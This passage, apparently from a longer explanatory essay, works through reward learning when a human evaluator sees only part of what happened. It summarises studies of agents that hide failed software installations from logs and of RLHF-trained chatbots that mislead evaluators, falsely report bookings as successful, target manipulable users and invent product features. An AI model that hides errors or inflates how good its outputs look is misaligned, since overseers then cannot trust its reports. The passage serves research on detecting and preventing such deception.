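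These results assume unlimited data. With only a few observations, behaviour can be the most informative source. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how much of the space of possible utility functions remained after 1 to 20 pieces of feedback in one small grid world. Demonstrations left the least space at every amount of feedback, because each one shows that the chosen action is better than all its alternatives at every state along the way. Comparisons did as well only at about 15 queries. In their theory, comparisons are more informative with unlimited data, because they can also rank bad sequences against each other.

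### States the agent never visits

Step-by-step rewards avoid the problem of shaping, but they only give information about states that have occurred. Suppose the living room also contains a plant pot, and the robot has never put dust in it. Two utility functions give 1 for dust in the bin and 0 for dust under the sofa or on the open floor. For dust in the pot, one gives 1.5, because the owner thinks it feeds the plant, and the other gives −10, because it kills the plant. Both imply the same reward for every evening so far, so the rewards haven't changed the robot's odds between them.

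One evening with dust in the pot would settle the question here, whereas no evening in front of the wall camera could help. The robot can work out whether the test is worthwhile. Suppose it starts at even odds and has *m* evenings left. If the owner likes the result, using the pot gains 0.5 per evening over the bin. If not, the robot loses 11 on the first evening and goes back to the bin. The test is worthwhile if 0.5 × 0.5*m* exceeds 0.5 × 11, so the robot needs more than 22 evenings. If the bad outcome were worth −1,000 instead of −10, it would need more than 2,002. A sensible agent may therefore leave some questions permanently unanswered, especially questions about states that could be disastrous.

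The owner's behaviour can give some evidence about places nobody goes. If the owner has had the pot for years, always acts optimally and never puts dust in it, dust in the pot is probably not better than dust in the bin. That counts against a utility of 1.5 for dust in the pot, but it can't distinguish 0.9 from −10, since the owner would avoid the pot in either case. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal demonstrator's behaviour places almost no constraint on the utilities of unvisited states, except that they can't be high enough to draw the demonstrator there.

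The agent in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* has a harder version of this problem. Its utility function assigns values to whole sequences of states, which get longer at every step, so it never sees the same sequence twice. Past rewards help it predict future ones only if its prior favours functions that relate the values of different sequences, such as those that add up a value for each state.

### Adding structure or changing the environment

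One way to fill the gap is to assume that utility depends on a few features that many states share. Suppose the robot models utility as a constant, plus one weight if dust is visible and another if it is still in the room. The bin has neither feature and gets 1, so the constant is 1. The sofa has only the second and gets 0, so that weight is −1. The open floor has both and also gets 0, so the weight on visibility is 0. Dust in the pot is out of sight but still in the room, so the robot infers that its utility is 0.

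The robot has now settled the question without touching the plant, but it has ruled out both original candidates, 1.5 and −10. If the owner does care about the plant, the missing feature makes the robot certain of a wrong answer.

The other way is to collect evidence in several environments. Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environments and ask whether experiments can remove all ambiguity except scale and an added constant, which never affect behaviour in their setting. A small number of environments is enough if the learner can set any rules for how actions change the state and the person acts optimally in each environment.

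Changing how much a person cares about the future can also help. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover the utilities up to a constant. At a discount factor of 0.9, under both functions in the table above, sweeping at once and keeping the room spotless is worth 9 more than never sweeping. At 0.5, the difference is 1 under the first function and still 9 under the second, so an owner with the first function would neglect the sweeping more often than at 0.9.

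A learner that does well in one environment may do badly in another. Suppose sweeping succeeds nine times in ten, and the robot has learned only that sweeping has an average utility of 0.9. Success could be worth 1 and failure 0, or success 0 and failure 9. With a better brush that succeeds 99 times in 100, the average rises to 0.99 in the first case and falls to 0.09 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if utility can depend on the outcome of an action, data that reveal only such averages place essentially no limit on the values a learner might infer wherever the probabilities have changed. Rewards for individual outcomes would avoid this problem.

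Larian and colleagues prove that one environment can leave utilities ambiguous even with unlimited feedback. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of features and that feedback contains no errors. The feedback consists of demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, and each piece shows that one sequence is at least as good as another. In a home without plants, every sequence scores 0 on the feature "dust in a plant pot", so the weight on that feature cancels from every comparison. The robot could visit every state in the home and still learn nothing about that weight. The theorem covers any combination of features that never varies in one environment but does in another. Some wrong set of weights will then fit all the feedback from the first environment but conflict with feedback from the second.

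To see how much the layout matters, they generated 200 random grids of two rows and three columns, with grey and white cells and one cell where the task ends, making 40 grids for each number of grey cells from one to five. For each grid, they computed every optimal demonstration and then all the pairs of weights that would fit. The possible weights formed only a thin wedge for some grids and a much larger region for others, typically those with more grey cells.

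This confirms that the layout affects what one can learn, but it doesn't fully test the theorem. The calculation used only demonstrations, although under the paper's theory unlimited comparisons would narrow the region further. With just two features, a thin wedge requires constraints in two independent directions, so those grids aren't missing a direction in the theorem's sense. They remain ambiguous because demonstrations show which option is best but not by how much.

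A second experiment gives better evidence that varied environments help. Larian and colleagues built a teaching algorithm that picks the environments that add the most new constraints, then picks feedback within them. In one test, it chose from a pool of 6 × 6 grid worlds that shared the same true weights. It used between 4.3 and 6.9 environments on average, depending on the type of feedback, and the weights it taught led to optimal behaviour in held-out grids. Random teaching with the same number of queries did clearly worse despite using slightly more environments, so the choice of environments and queries mattered more than the number of environments. But the algorithm was given the true weights and used them to choose its lessons, whereas a robot trying to infer its owner's utility function would have to choose without them.

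## What happens when rewards from a partly informed evaluator are taken at face value?

If a camera shows the evaluator what is under the sofa, the cleaning robot can safely treat every reward as a judgment of the actual room. Many learning methods treat feedback as if the evaluator had seen the true state, even when the evaluator has seen much less. We can call a system that does this a face-value learner.

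The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. It follows the same two steps as OpenAI's video-clip experiments, and a program called the reward model predicts people's judgments of the chatbot's outputs. Lang and colleagues work out what RLHF maximises when people see only part of what happened.

### How good things look to the evaluator

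A belief matrix, B, describes the evaluator's beliefs. It has a row for each observation sequence and a column for each state sequence. Each entry is the probability the evaluator gives to that state sequence after seeing that observation sequence, so every row adds up to 1. The beliefs don't have to be accurate, and the evaluator doesn't have to reach them by Bayes' rule.

Here is the belief matrix for one evening with only the wall camera, if the owner suspects that one bare floor in five has dust under the sofa.

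| What the camera shows | Dust in the bin | Dust under the sofa | Dust on the open floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare floor | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Dusty floor | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let G be the list of true returns, one for each state sequence. For a "clean" owner, G is 1 for the bin and 0 for the other two places. To find how good a picture looks to the owner, we multiply each entry in its row of B by the matching return and add the results. A bare floor comes to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and a dusty floor comes to 0. These two numbers are the entries of B·G.

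For a partly informed evaluator, *d* in the choice formula is the difference between two entries of B·G. From this owner's 69% preference for a bare floor (with β = 1), a face-value learner can correctly infer that *d* is 0.8, but it treats *d* as a difference between two states of the room. It therefore concludes that the dust's actual location, whether in the bin or under the sofa, is 0.8 better than the open floor.

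Up to an added constant, it therefore learns the observation return,

G_obs(*s*) = (B·G)(O(*s*)),

where *s* is a state sequence and O(*s*) is what the evaluator sees when *s* happens. Its best policy is the one with the highest average observation return, J_obs, while the evaluator wants the policy with the highest average true return, J. A learner that took the owner's mean rewards at face value would have the same problem, because the owner enters 0.8 for a bare floor wherever the dust is.

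This derivation assumes observations are deterministic, so a given state always looks the same to the evaluator. Suppose instead that a faulty camera made the same state look 4 better than the alternative half the time and no better the other half. The evaluator would prefer it 98% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, or 74% overall. Converting 74% back into a difference gives about 1.05, while the average difference is 2.

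In the living room, the robot finishes binning in time on only nine evenings in ten, so binning has an average observation return of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Pushing has an average of 0.8, so a robot that takes the rewards at face value pushes. It would still push if the owner were more suspicious. For example, if the owner thought half of all bare floors hid dust, the averages would be 0.45 for binning and 0.5 for pushing.

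Lang and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that the owner can't solve this problem in general by answering the comparisons more cleverly. The robot has to give the bin and the sofa the same score because they look the same, so it never has a reason to prefer the bin. If that score is higher than the score for a dusty floor, the robot pushes, because pushing always produces a bare floor. If it is lower, the robot leaves the dust where it is.

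The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly which policy the agent was following and reasoned perfectly about its effects. An owner who knew the robot always pushed would give a bare floor a reward of 0, and one who knew it always aimed for the bin would give a reward of 1. J_obs would then equal J for both policies. Lang and colleagues prove this in general but call the assumptions unrealistic.

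### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can be wrong in two directions. The overestimation error of a state sequence is how much better it looks than it is, and the underestimation error is how much worse it looks than it is:

E⁺(*s*) = max(0, G_obs(*s*) − G(*s*)),

E⁻(*s*) = max(0, G(*s*) − G_obs(*s*)).

Dust in the bin looks worth 0.8 but is worth 1, so its underestimation error is 0.2. Dust under the sofa also looks worth 0.8 but is worth 0, so its overestimation error is 0.8. Averaging over evenings gives the following values for the two policies.

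| Policy | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry dust to the bin | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Push dust under the sofa | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the reference policy and has a higher average overestimation error. It shows overjustification if it is truly worse than the reference policy and has a lower average underestimation error.

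Neither definition mentions intentions. The authors call inflation deceptive because it systematically produces false beliefs for the sake of something other than the truth. They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, so the adviser is better informed but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

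Pushing dust under the sofa is deceptive inflation relative to using the bin. It also counts as overjustification because it reduces the owner's underestimation. That reduction happens only because there is no longer a clean room for the owner to doubt. The definition of overjustification is therefore broader than its name suggests, since it covers behavior that doesn't justify anything to the owner.

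The paper's main result, Theorem 4.5, is that a face-value learner that goes wrong must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. More precisely, suppose observations are deterministic, a policy π* is truly optimal but doesn't have the highest J_obs, and a policy π_obs has the highest J_obs but isn't truly optimal. Then π_obs shows at least one of the two failures relative to π*.

The proof needs only a little algebra. For any state sequence, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, since at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over the sequences that a policy produces gives

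average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J.

Switching from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J rises. Since this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, either overestimation rises, underestimation falls, or both. If overestimation rises, π_obs meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because J_obs also rises. If underestimation falls, π_obs meets the definition of overjustification, because J also falls. In the living room example, the difference rises by 0.98, from −0.18 to 0.8, with 0.8 of the rise coming from more overestimation and 0.18 from less underestimation.

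The theorem leaves out ties, which can matter. Suppose the robot always gets the dust to the bin in time and the owner never suspects anything. Both policies then have an apparent value of 1, so a face-value learner might choose either. If it pushes, the owner ends up with dust under the sofa every evening, and overestimation rises from 0 to 1. This isn't deceptive inflation, because pushing doesn't look *better* than binning, and it isn't overjustification, because underestimation is 0 under both policies.

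The theorem also does not imply that a bad policy always looks better than it is. Suppose the evaluator cannot tell an outcome worth 3 from one worth −10, or an outcome worth 2 from one worth 1, and always considers both possibilities equally likely. The first pair looks worth −3.5 and the second looks worth 1.5. A face-value learner will avoid the outcome worth 3 and may choose the one worth 2, which is better than it looks but worse than the outcome it avoided.

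### Hidden errors and needless logs

Lang and colleagues work through two examples in which an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. In one, the agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the card. The drivers are worth 1 and CUDA is worth another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and a further *r* if the agent suppressed the error message.

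If the log mentions only the drivers, either the agent stopped there or it hid a failure. Let *p*_H be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. The log then looks worth

(1 − *p*_H) × 1 + *p*_H × (−4 − *r*) = 1 − *p*_H(5 + *r*).

The table shows the agent's options once it has installed the drivers, with *r* = 1. In the first pair of columns, the CUDA installation works half the time and the evaluator has *p*_H = 0.5. In the second pair, the installation works a tenth of the time and the evaluator has *p*_H = 0.9.

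| Next action | True value (works 50%) | Apparent value (*p*_H = 0.5) | True value (works 10%) | Apparent value (*p*_H = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, installing with full logging is best, but hiding errors looks better to the evaluator. A learner that takes the evaluator's rewards at face value therefore hides errors. This is a case of deceptive inflation, with the evaluator's average overestimation rising from 0 to 1.5.

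The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails. An open failure looks worth −4 and a hidden one looks worth 1 − *p*_H(5 + *r*), so hiding looks better whenever *p*_H < 5/(5 + *r*). With *r* = 1, the evaluator has to be more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure before the agent stops hiding errors, but with *r* = 5, more than 50% is enough. Suspicion can deter hiding here, unlike in the living room, because the agent can show that it isn't hiding anything.

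In the second case, CUDA is so unlikely to work that the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a suspicious evaluator may take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so the agent attempts the CUDA installation with full logging just to avoid suspicion. This behavior, called overjustification, gives 3.5 less true utility than stopping.

A more trusting evaluator wouldn't solve this problem, because the agent would then attempt the installation and hide any failure. No value of *p*_H makes a face-value learner stop. Attempting the installation with errors hidden produces either a visible success or the same log as stopping, so it always looks better than stopping.

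In the other example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log reports only failures. The agent can also ask for a verbose log that reports successes, but the evaluator finds this annoying and subtracts *r*. The paper's formulas imply that a successful installation with the default log is worth 5 and a failure −1. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the evaluator believes with probability *p*_D that the agent installed it with the default log.

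Suppose NumPy installs successfully half the time and *r* = 1. The values below count only what happens after Python is installed.

| Next action | True value | Apparent value (*p*_D = 0.9) | Apparent value (*p*_D = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the evaluator is too trusting, the agent skips NumPy and gets credit for it anyway, and if the evaluator is too sceptical, the agent produces a log that nobody wants. The agent switches between these behaviours when 5*p*_D = 1.5, or *p*_D = 0.3. It never installs NumPy with the default log, which is what the evaluator would want, because stopping always looks better.

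Lang and colleagues also tested these predictions in simulation. They fitted a reward model to the choice probabilities of a synthetic evaluator, computed the best policy for that reward model, and repeated this for different penalties and levels of belief. In the CUDA example, the agent switched exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, it did so in all but four cases, where the theory predicted that it would stop but it chose the verbose log.

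A likely reason for the four misses is that the experiments gave each state its own reward, while the derivation lets the learner assign any return to a whole sequence. Rewards for single states can reproduce the evaluator's impressions exactly in the CUDA example, but not in the NumPy example. There, a log that mentions only Python gets extra credit because NumPy might also be there, and this credit doesn't belong to any one state. The closest fit undervalues stopping, which would explain why the agent sometimes chose the verbose log instead. The experiments check the algebra well, but they can't show whether real evaluators behave like the synthetic one.

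### Evidence from language models

Experiments with language models have found that training on imperfect feedback can make wrong outputs more convincing. But an evaluator can approve a wrong output without having a false belief. Suppose an evaluator approves programs that they think each have a 60% chance of being correct. If 60% of those programs are correct, the evaluator's beliefs are accurate, even though 40% of the approvals are mistakes. Evidence of deceptive inflation therefore has to show that evaluators overestimated how good the outputs were, not just that they approved some wrong ones.

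In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) limited the evaluators' time instead of hiding anything from them. They gave 35 people three minutes each to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, where the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Another 10 people, experienced in Python, had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

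Training the models on these evaluators' judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used cheaper substitutes. For the questions, they trained one reward model on earlier judgments of similar arguments and another on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

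| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | All judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness itself, correctness rose and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than RLHF itself.

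Most of these numbers measure errors, which don't necessarily reflect false beliefs. The evaluators also reported their confidence, and after the model was trained they approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence. But the payment scheme makes their confidence hard to interpret, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one with full confidence, and $2 for saying they were unsure. Someone with even odds of being right could therefore expect $5 by claiming to be certain, which is more than they would earn by admitting they were unsure.

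Other parts of the study show better signs of false belief. One evaluator wrote that the statistics in an argument supported the answer, but the model had made them up. Another was convinced by a program that passed four of the evaluator's own tests, although it passed only 26.8% of the full set. The 58.5% error rate also suggests false belief, because people with accurate beliefs pick whichever answer is more likely to be right, so in the long run they can't do worse than a coin flip. That rate comes from a reweighted sample of only 250 questions, though, and the other two rates stayed below 50%.

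*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a closer match to the CUDA example. In one of its tasks, a chatbot tries to book something for a user, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training on this feedback, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip or carried on as if there had been no error.

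A language model simulated these users, so the experiment shows that such feedback can teach a chatbot to make false statements, but not that any person believed them. The other tasks resemble deceptive inflation less. In one, the chatbot learned to agree with users' political views, which pleases users without necessarily giving them a false belief about what it has done.

Williams and colleagues also found that the chatbot could learn to treat users differently. In a therapy-based task, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users who would reward it for doing so, even when they were just 2% of the total. It identified these users from hints about their character. This complicates the model with a single belief matrix, because an agent that can tell evaluators apart can exploit the weaknesses of each.

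The most direct evidence of false belief comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), because people in that study rated a shopping-advice chatbot both before and after learning how things had turned out. The chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. It might tell a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution that a product had it when it didn't.

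The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on feedback given straight after the conversation, and another on feedback given after a simulation had shown what the customer bought and whether it met their needs. A language model played the customers during training. The researchers then tested each version on a separate group of 100 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
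|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two chatbots differed by only 0.05, which is well within chance for a sample of this size. Once they knew the outcome, their average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by 1.09, while their rating of the other hardly changed.

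Someone who knowingly takes a gamble can still be disappointed, so a lower rating after bad news doesn't by itself show that they held a false belief. But people with accurate expectations have good surprises as well as bad ones, and these should roughly cancel out on average. A fall of more than a point suggests that people had expected too much. Some of the fall might instead come from people reacting more strongly to bad surprises than to good ones.

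The utility scores avoid that problem. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on the price. Anyone could get 0 by buying nothing, so people with accurate beliefs shouldn't average less than 0 in the long run. The average of −0.16 therefore also points to false beliefs, although it is less than two standard errors below zero.

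Feedback given after the outcome works better because it removes the reward for raising false hopes. In Liang and colleagues' method, the simulated outcome depends on what the customer does but not on what the chatbot said would happen, so even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the customer too optimistic.

This only works if the outcome includes whatever the evaluator couldn't see before. A simulation that showed the cleaning robot's owner another week of pictures from the wall camera wouldn't help, because the dust under the sofa would still be out of view.

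## What can be inferred when the evaluator's beliefs are known?

A face-value learner goes wrong because it treats the owner's rating of a picture as a rating of what was actually in the room. A robot that knows what the owner believes on seeing each picture can treat the rating as an average over the possibilities and try to work backwards to the values that were averaged. How much it can recover depends on how many different averages it sees.

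Suppose dust in the bin is worth 9 to the owner and dust under the sofa is worth 0. The robot has no shortlist of candidate utility functions like "clean" and "tidy", so it treats any two numbers as possible values for these utilities. When the camera shows a bare floor, the owner assigns probability 2/3 to the dust being in the bin and 1/3 to it being under the sofa, and enters the expected utility as the reward, 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 0 = 6.

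The robot now has one equation, 2/3 × *u*(bin) + 1/3 × *u*(sofa) = 6. The true values satisfy it, but so do *u*(bin) = 6 and *u*(sofa) = 6, or *u*(bin) = 0 and *u*(sofa) = 18. The solutions form a line along which lowering *u*(bin) by 1 raises *u*(sofa) by 2. Even a thousand more evenings like this one would not narrow them down, because each would produce the same reward of 6.

On some evenings, though, the picture also shows a crumpled sofa cover. The owner then gives the bin a probability of only 1/4 and enters 1/4 × 9 + 3/4 × 0 = 2.25. This gives the robot a second equation, and 9 and 0 are the only values that satisfy both. The robot can infer these values without either of them knowing where the dust is. Even if the crumpled cover has nothing to do with the dust, it helps because it changes the owner's beliefs in a way the robot knows about.

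With three hiding places, the robot needs three beliefs, none of which is a weighted average of the other two. Lang and colleagues describe a case with three states and three possible observations. The probabilities of the observations differ from state to state, so anyone who could observe the same state repeatedly would eventually identify it. But the probabilities for one state are the average of those for the other two. If the evaluator starts out thinking the states equally likely, the three beliefs are (4/9, 2/9, 3/9), (2/9, 4/9, 3/9) and (3/9, 3/9, 3/9). The last belief is the average of the other two, so its mean reward is the average of theirs, and the robot learns nothing new from it. Adding 1 to the first two utilities and subtracting 2 from the third would leave every mean reward unchanged.

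### Sampled rewards give more away

If the owner enters sampled rewards, one belief is enough in the two-place example. Under (2/3, 1/3), the owner enters 9 on about two thirds of the evenings and 0 on the rest. The robot sees both utilities and only has to work out which belongs to which place. It knows that the owner's samples put the dust in the bin two thirds of the time, so the more frequent number belongs to the bin. After nine evenings with six 9s and three 0s, the evidence favours this assignment by 2³ = 8 to 1.

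This fails if the two probabilities are equal, because 9 and 0 would then appear equally often under either assignment of utilities. It is slow if they are nearly equal. At 0.51 and 0.49, even 900 evenings with typical frequencies would favour the right assignment by only about 2 to 1. The crumpled cover would then be useful again.

Unequal probabilities may also fail to determine what each place is worth when there are more than two places. Suppose the owner assigns probability 1/2 to the bin, 1/3 to the sofa and 1/6 to a spot behind the curtain, and enters 9 half the time and 0 half the time. The bin could be worth 9 and the other two places nothing, or the sofa and the curtain could each be worth 9 and the bin nothing, because 1/3 and 1/6 also add up to 1/2.

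The agent in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* expects sampled rewards, but it can't count frequencies like this. The history grows at every step, so the agent gets just one draw from each belief.

### The general result for comparisons

Lang and colleagues assume an evaluator who judges by expected value, and ask how much a learner that knows the belief matrix B and the evaluator's sharpness β can infer from unlimited comparisons. Their answer uses two ideas from linear algebra, the kernel and the image.

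B averages the returns using the evaluator's beliefs to give how good each observation sequence looks. Some changes to the returns don't affect these averages. With the belief (2/3, 1/3), for instance, adding 1 to the bin's return and subtracting 2 from the sofa's changes the average by 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. The kernel of B, written ker B, is the set of all changes to the returns that leave the average for every observation sequence the same.

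Lang and colleagues assume that every return is a discounted sum of state values. The table Γ turns a list of state values into a list of returns. Its image, im Γ, is the set of all return functions that can be produced this way. A return function that gives bonuses for particular combinations of states may fall outside this set.

Theorem 5.2 says that a return function G̃ fits all the comparisons exactly when

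G̃ = G + G′ + *c*,

where G is the true return function, *c* is a constant, and G′ belongs to both ker B and im Γ. Lang and colleagues call this overlap, ker B ∩ im Γ, the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the comparisons fix the return up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

Each probability in the choice formula corresponds to exactly one difference in apparent value, so G̃ fits all the comparisons if and only if B·G̃ and B·G differ by the same constant *c* everywhere. Each row of B sums to 1, so B·*c* = *c*. Therefore B·(G̃ − G − *c*) = 0, which means G̃ − G − *c* is in the kernel. It is also in the image, because G̃ and G both come from state values and, with a fixed horizon, so does any constant. Conversely, adding G′ does not change any apparent value, and adding *c* shifts both sides of every comparison equally, so the choice probabilities stay the same.

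We can check this with the bin and the sofa. To the owner, the two kinds of evening look worth 6 and 2.25, so comparisons reveal a difference of 3.75. The probability that the dust is in the bin differs by 2/3 − 1/4 = 5/12 between them, so the bin must be 3.75 / (5/12) = 9 better than the sofa. The robot can't tell whether the bin and the sofa are worth 9 and 0 or 10 and 1, but it can infer that the dust should go in the bin.

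### Why this ambiguity can change the best policy

Potential shaping also leaves a learner unsure about the values of states, but this is harmless because shaping only moves value between the steps of a sequence.

A change in ker B ∩ im Γ alters the returns of individual sequences and cancels out only when the evaluator averages over sequences that look alike. The agent can often tell those sequences apart, and can deliberately choose one.

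One owner suspects that one bare floor in five has dust under the sofa. Adding 1 to the value of dust in the bin and subtracting 4 from the value of dust under the sofa doesn't change this owner's rewards, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. All the return functions in this table therefore give a reward of 0.8 for a bare floor and 0 for a dusty one. The last two columns assume, as before, that binning succeeds in time on nine evenings in ten.

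| Return function | Bin | Sofa | Open floor | Value of binning | Value of pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bin and sofa equally good | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Sofa better than bin | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 2 |

If "clean" and "tidy" were the only candidates for the owner's utility function, the robot could tell which was correct by knowing how suspicious the owner is. But here the robot doesn't have a short list of candidates.

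The second row is the observation return, which is what a face-value learner would infer. It fits the feedback even though the robot now knows exactly what the owner believes. The observation return gives every state sequence the value of its picture, so averaging it over sequences that share a picture gives that same value, whatever the weights. It therefore fits all the feedback as long as a given state always looks the same and the evaluator considers only sequences that could have produced the picture. The robot can rule it out only if no list of state values could produce it.

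More generally, Lang and colleagues show that if *k* sequences share a picture, *k* − 1 numbers remain free in the kernel. Whenever observations are deterministic and two sequences share a picture, the kernel is nonzero and the learner has to rely on im Γ.

Random noise is easier to deal with than a blind spot. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an evaluator judges two states worth −1 and 2, and the observation points to the right state two times in three. The evaluator's beliefs are then (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), so the evaluator values the two observations at 0 and 1. As in the example with the crumpled cover, there are two independent beliefs for two unknowns, so the learner can recover the difference of 3 between the states' values.

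This works even if the learner doesn't know what the evaluator saw each time. With β = 1, the evaluator picks the better state about 57.7% of the time, so a learner that took these choices at face value would conclude that the state is only 0.31 better. A learner that knows how the noise works can allow for the times when the evaluator saw the two observations the wrong way round or saw the same one twice. It can then infer that the evaluator prefers the better-looking observation 73% of the time, which corresponds to an apparent difference of 1 and therefore a true difference of 3.

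### Two logs with different answers

State values make up for what the evaluator doesn't see in only some of the software examples. In the NumPy example, a log that mentions only Python could result from either stopping or installing NumPy silently, so the evaluator's feedback on it gives only a weighted average of the two outcomes' values.

But the value of stopping follows from three other logs, each of which has only one explanation:

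- the agent does nothing;
- the agent tries to install NumPy without Python, and fails;
- the agent installs Python, then tries to install NumPy and fails.

The two failures differ only in whether Python is there, so the learner can compare them to find what Python is worth. Adding that to the value of doing nothing gives the value of stopping after Python. Suppose Python is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and the evaluator gives probability 0.9 to a silent NumPy installation and values the ambiguous log at 5.5. The learner knows that stopping is worth 1, so it can solve 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × *x* = 5.5 and find that Python and NumPy together are worth 6. Taking the 5.5 at face value would make stopping worth 5.5, which contradicts the other logs. Lang and colleagues prove that no ambiguity remains in this case.

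The argument works only if the evaluator judges some pointless behaviour. For example, no competent agent would try to install NumPy without Python, but if the evaluator never judged the log of such an attempt, the value of stopping would again be undetermined. The theorem assumes that the evaluator compares all the observation sequences that could occur.

In the CUDA example, some ambiguity remains. The log of a successful installation is the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The evaluator's observations never distinguish the states "installed with errors suppressed" and "installed with errors logged", so the feedback determines only the average of their values. Lang and colleagues point out that the learner could assign an arbitrarily high value to success with errors suppressed and still match every comparison.

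Even a small error can change the agent's behaviour. Both kinds of success have a true value of 11, but if the evaluator considers them equally likely after a visible success, values of 11.6 with errors suppressed and 10.4 with errors logged would fit just as well. With the earlier 50% chance of success and *r* = 1, suppressing errors is then worth 0.5 × 11.6 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.3, and logging them is worth 0.5 × 10.4 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.2. The learner therefore chooses to suppress errors, although the true values are 3 for suppressing them and 3.5 for logging them.

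Stopping after the drivers is hard to value too. In the NumPy example, the learner could start from the log for doing nothing, but here an empty log might conceal a failed attempt to install CUDA without the drivers. For simplicity, Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator is equally suspicious of an empty log and one that mentions only the drivers. If the evaluator were more suspicious of one log than the other, the learner could work out how much worse a hidden failure is than stopping. Suppose the evaluator gave a hidden failure probability 0.3 after an empty log and 0.5 after one that mentions only the drivers, and valued the logs at −1.8 and −2. The learner can work out from open failures that the drivers are worth 1, so the evaluator would value the second log at −0.8 if it were no more suspicious than the first. The extra 0.2 probability of a hidden failure therefore lowers the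 log's value by 1.2, so a hidden failure must be 1.2 / 0.2 = 6 worse than stopping.

Time can produce the same kind of variation in beliefs. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a system disappears into one of two hidden states that look identical to the evaluator, but it tends to stay longer in one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the states are equally likely at first and that at each step the system stays in state X with probability 0.2 and in state Y with probability 0.8. If it reappears after one step, the evaluator thinks it was in X with probability 0.8. If it reappears after two steps, the probabilities are equal, because staying once and then leaving has probability 0.2 × 0.8 for X and 0.8 × 0.2 for Y. The two absences give two independent equations for the values of X and Y, so the learner can find both. This works only if a step in a hidden state is worth the same however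 long the system has been there, and if the evaluator knows how the system moves between states.

### Trying it on a synthetic evaluator

If B and β are known, RLHF needs only a small change. The learner still looks for state values that predict the evaluator's choices, but it multiplies the returns by B before predicting. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the best fits are exactly the return functions their theorem allows. In a blog post about the paper, they call the procedure theoretical and say it seems worth exploring further.

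They tested it on the two software examples, using much the same procedure as in their face-value experiments. Each example has eight possible state sequences and so 28 pairs to compare. For each setting, all ten training runs led to the same policy. The penalty *r* was 1 throughout.

| Example | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Face-value learner | Learner that knows the beliefs | Best action |
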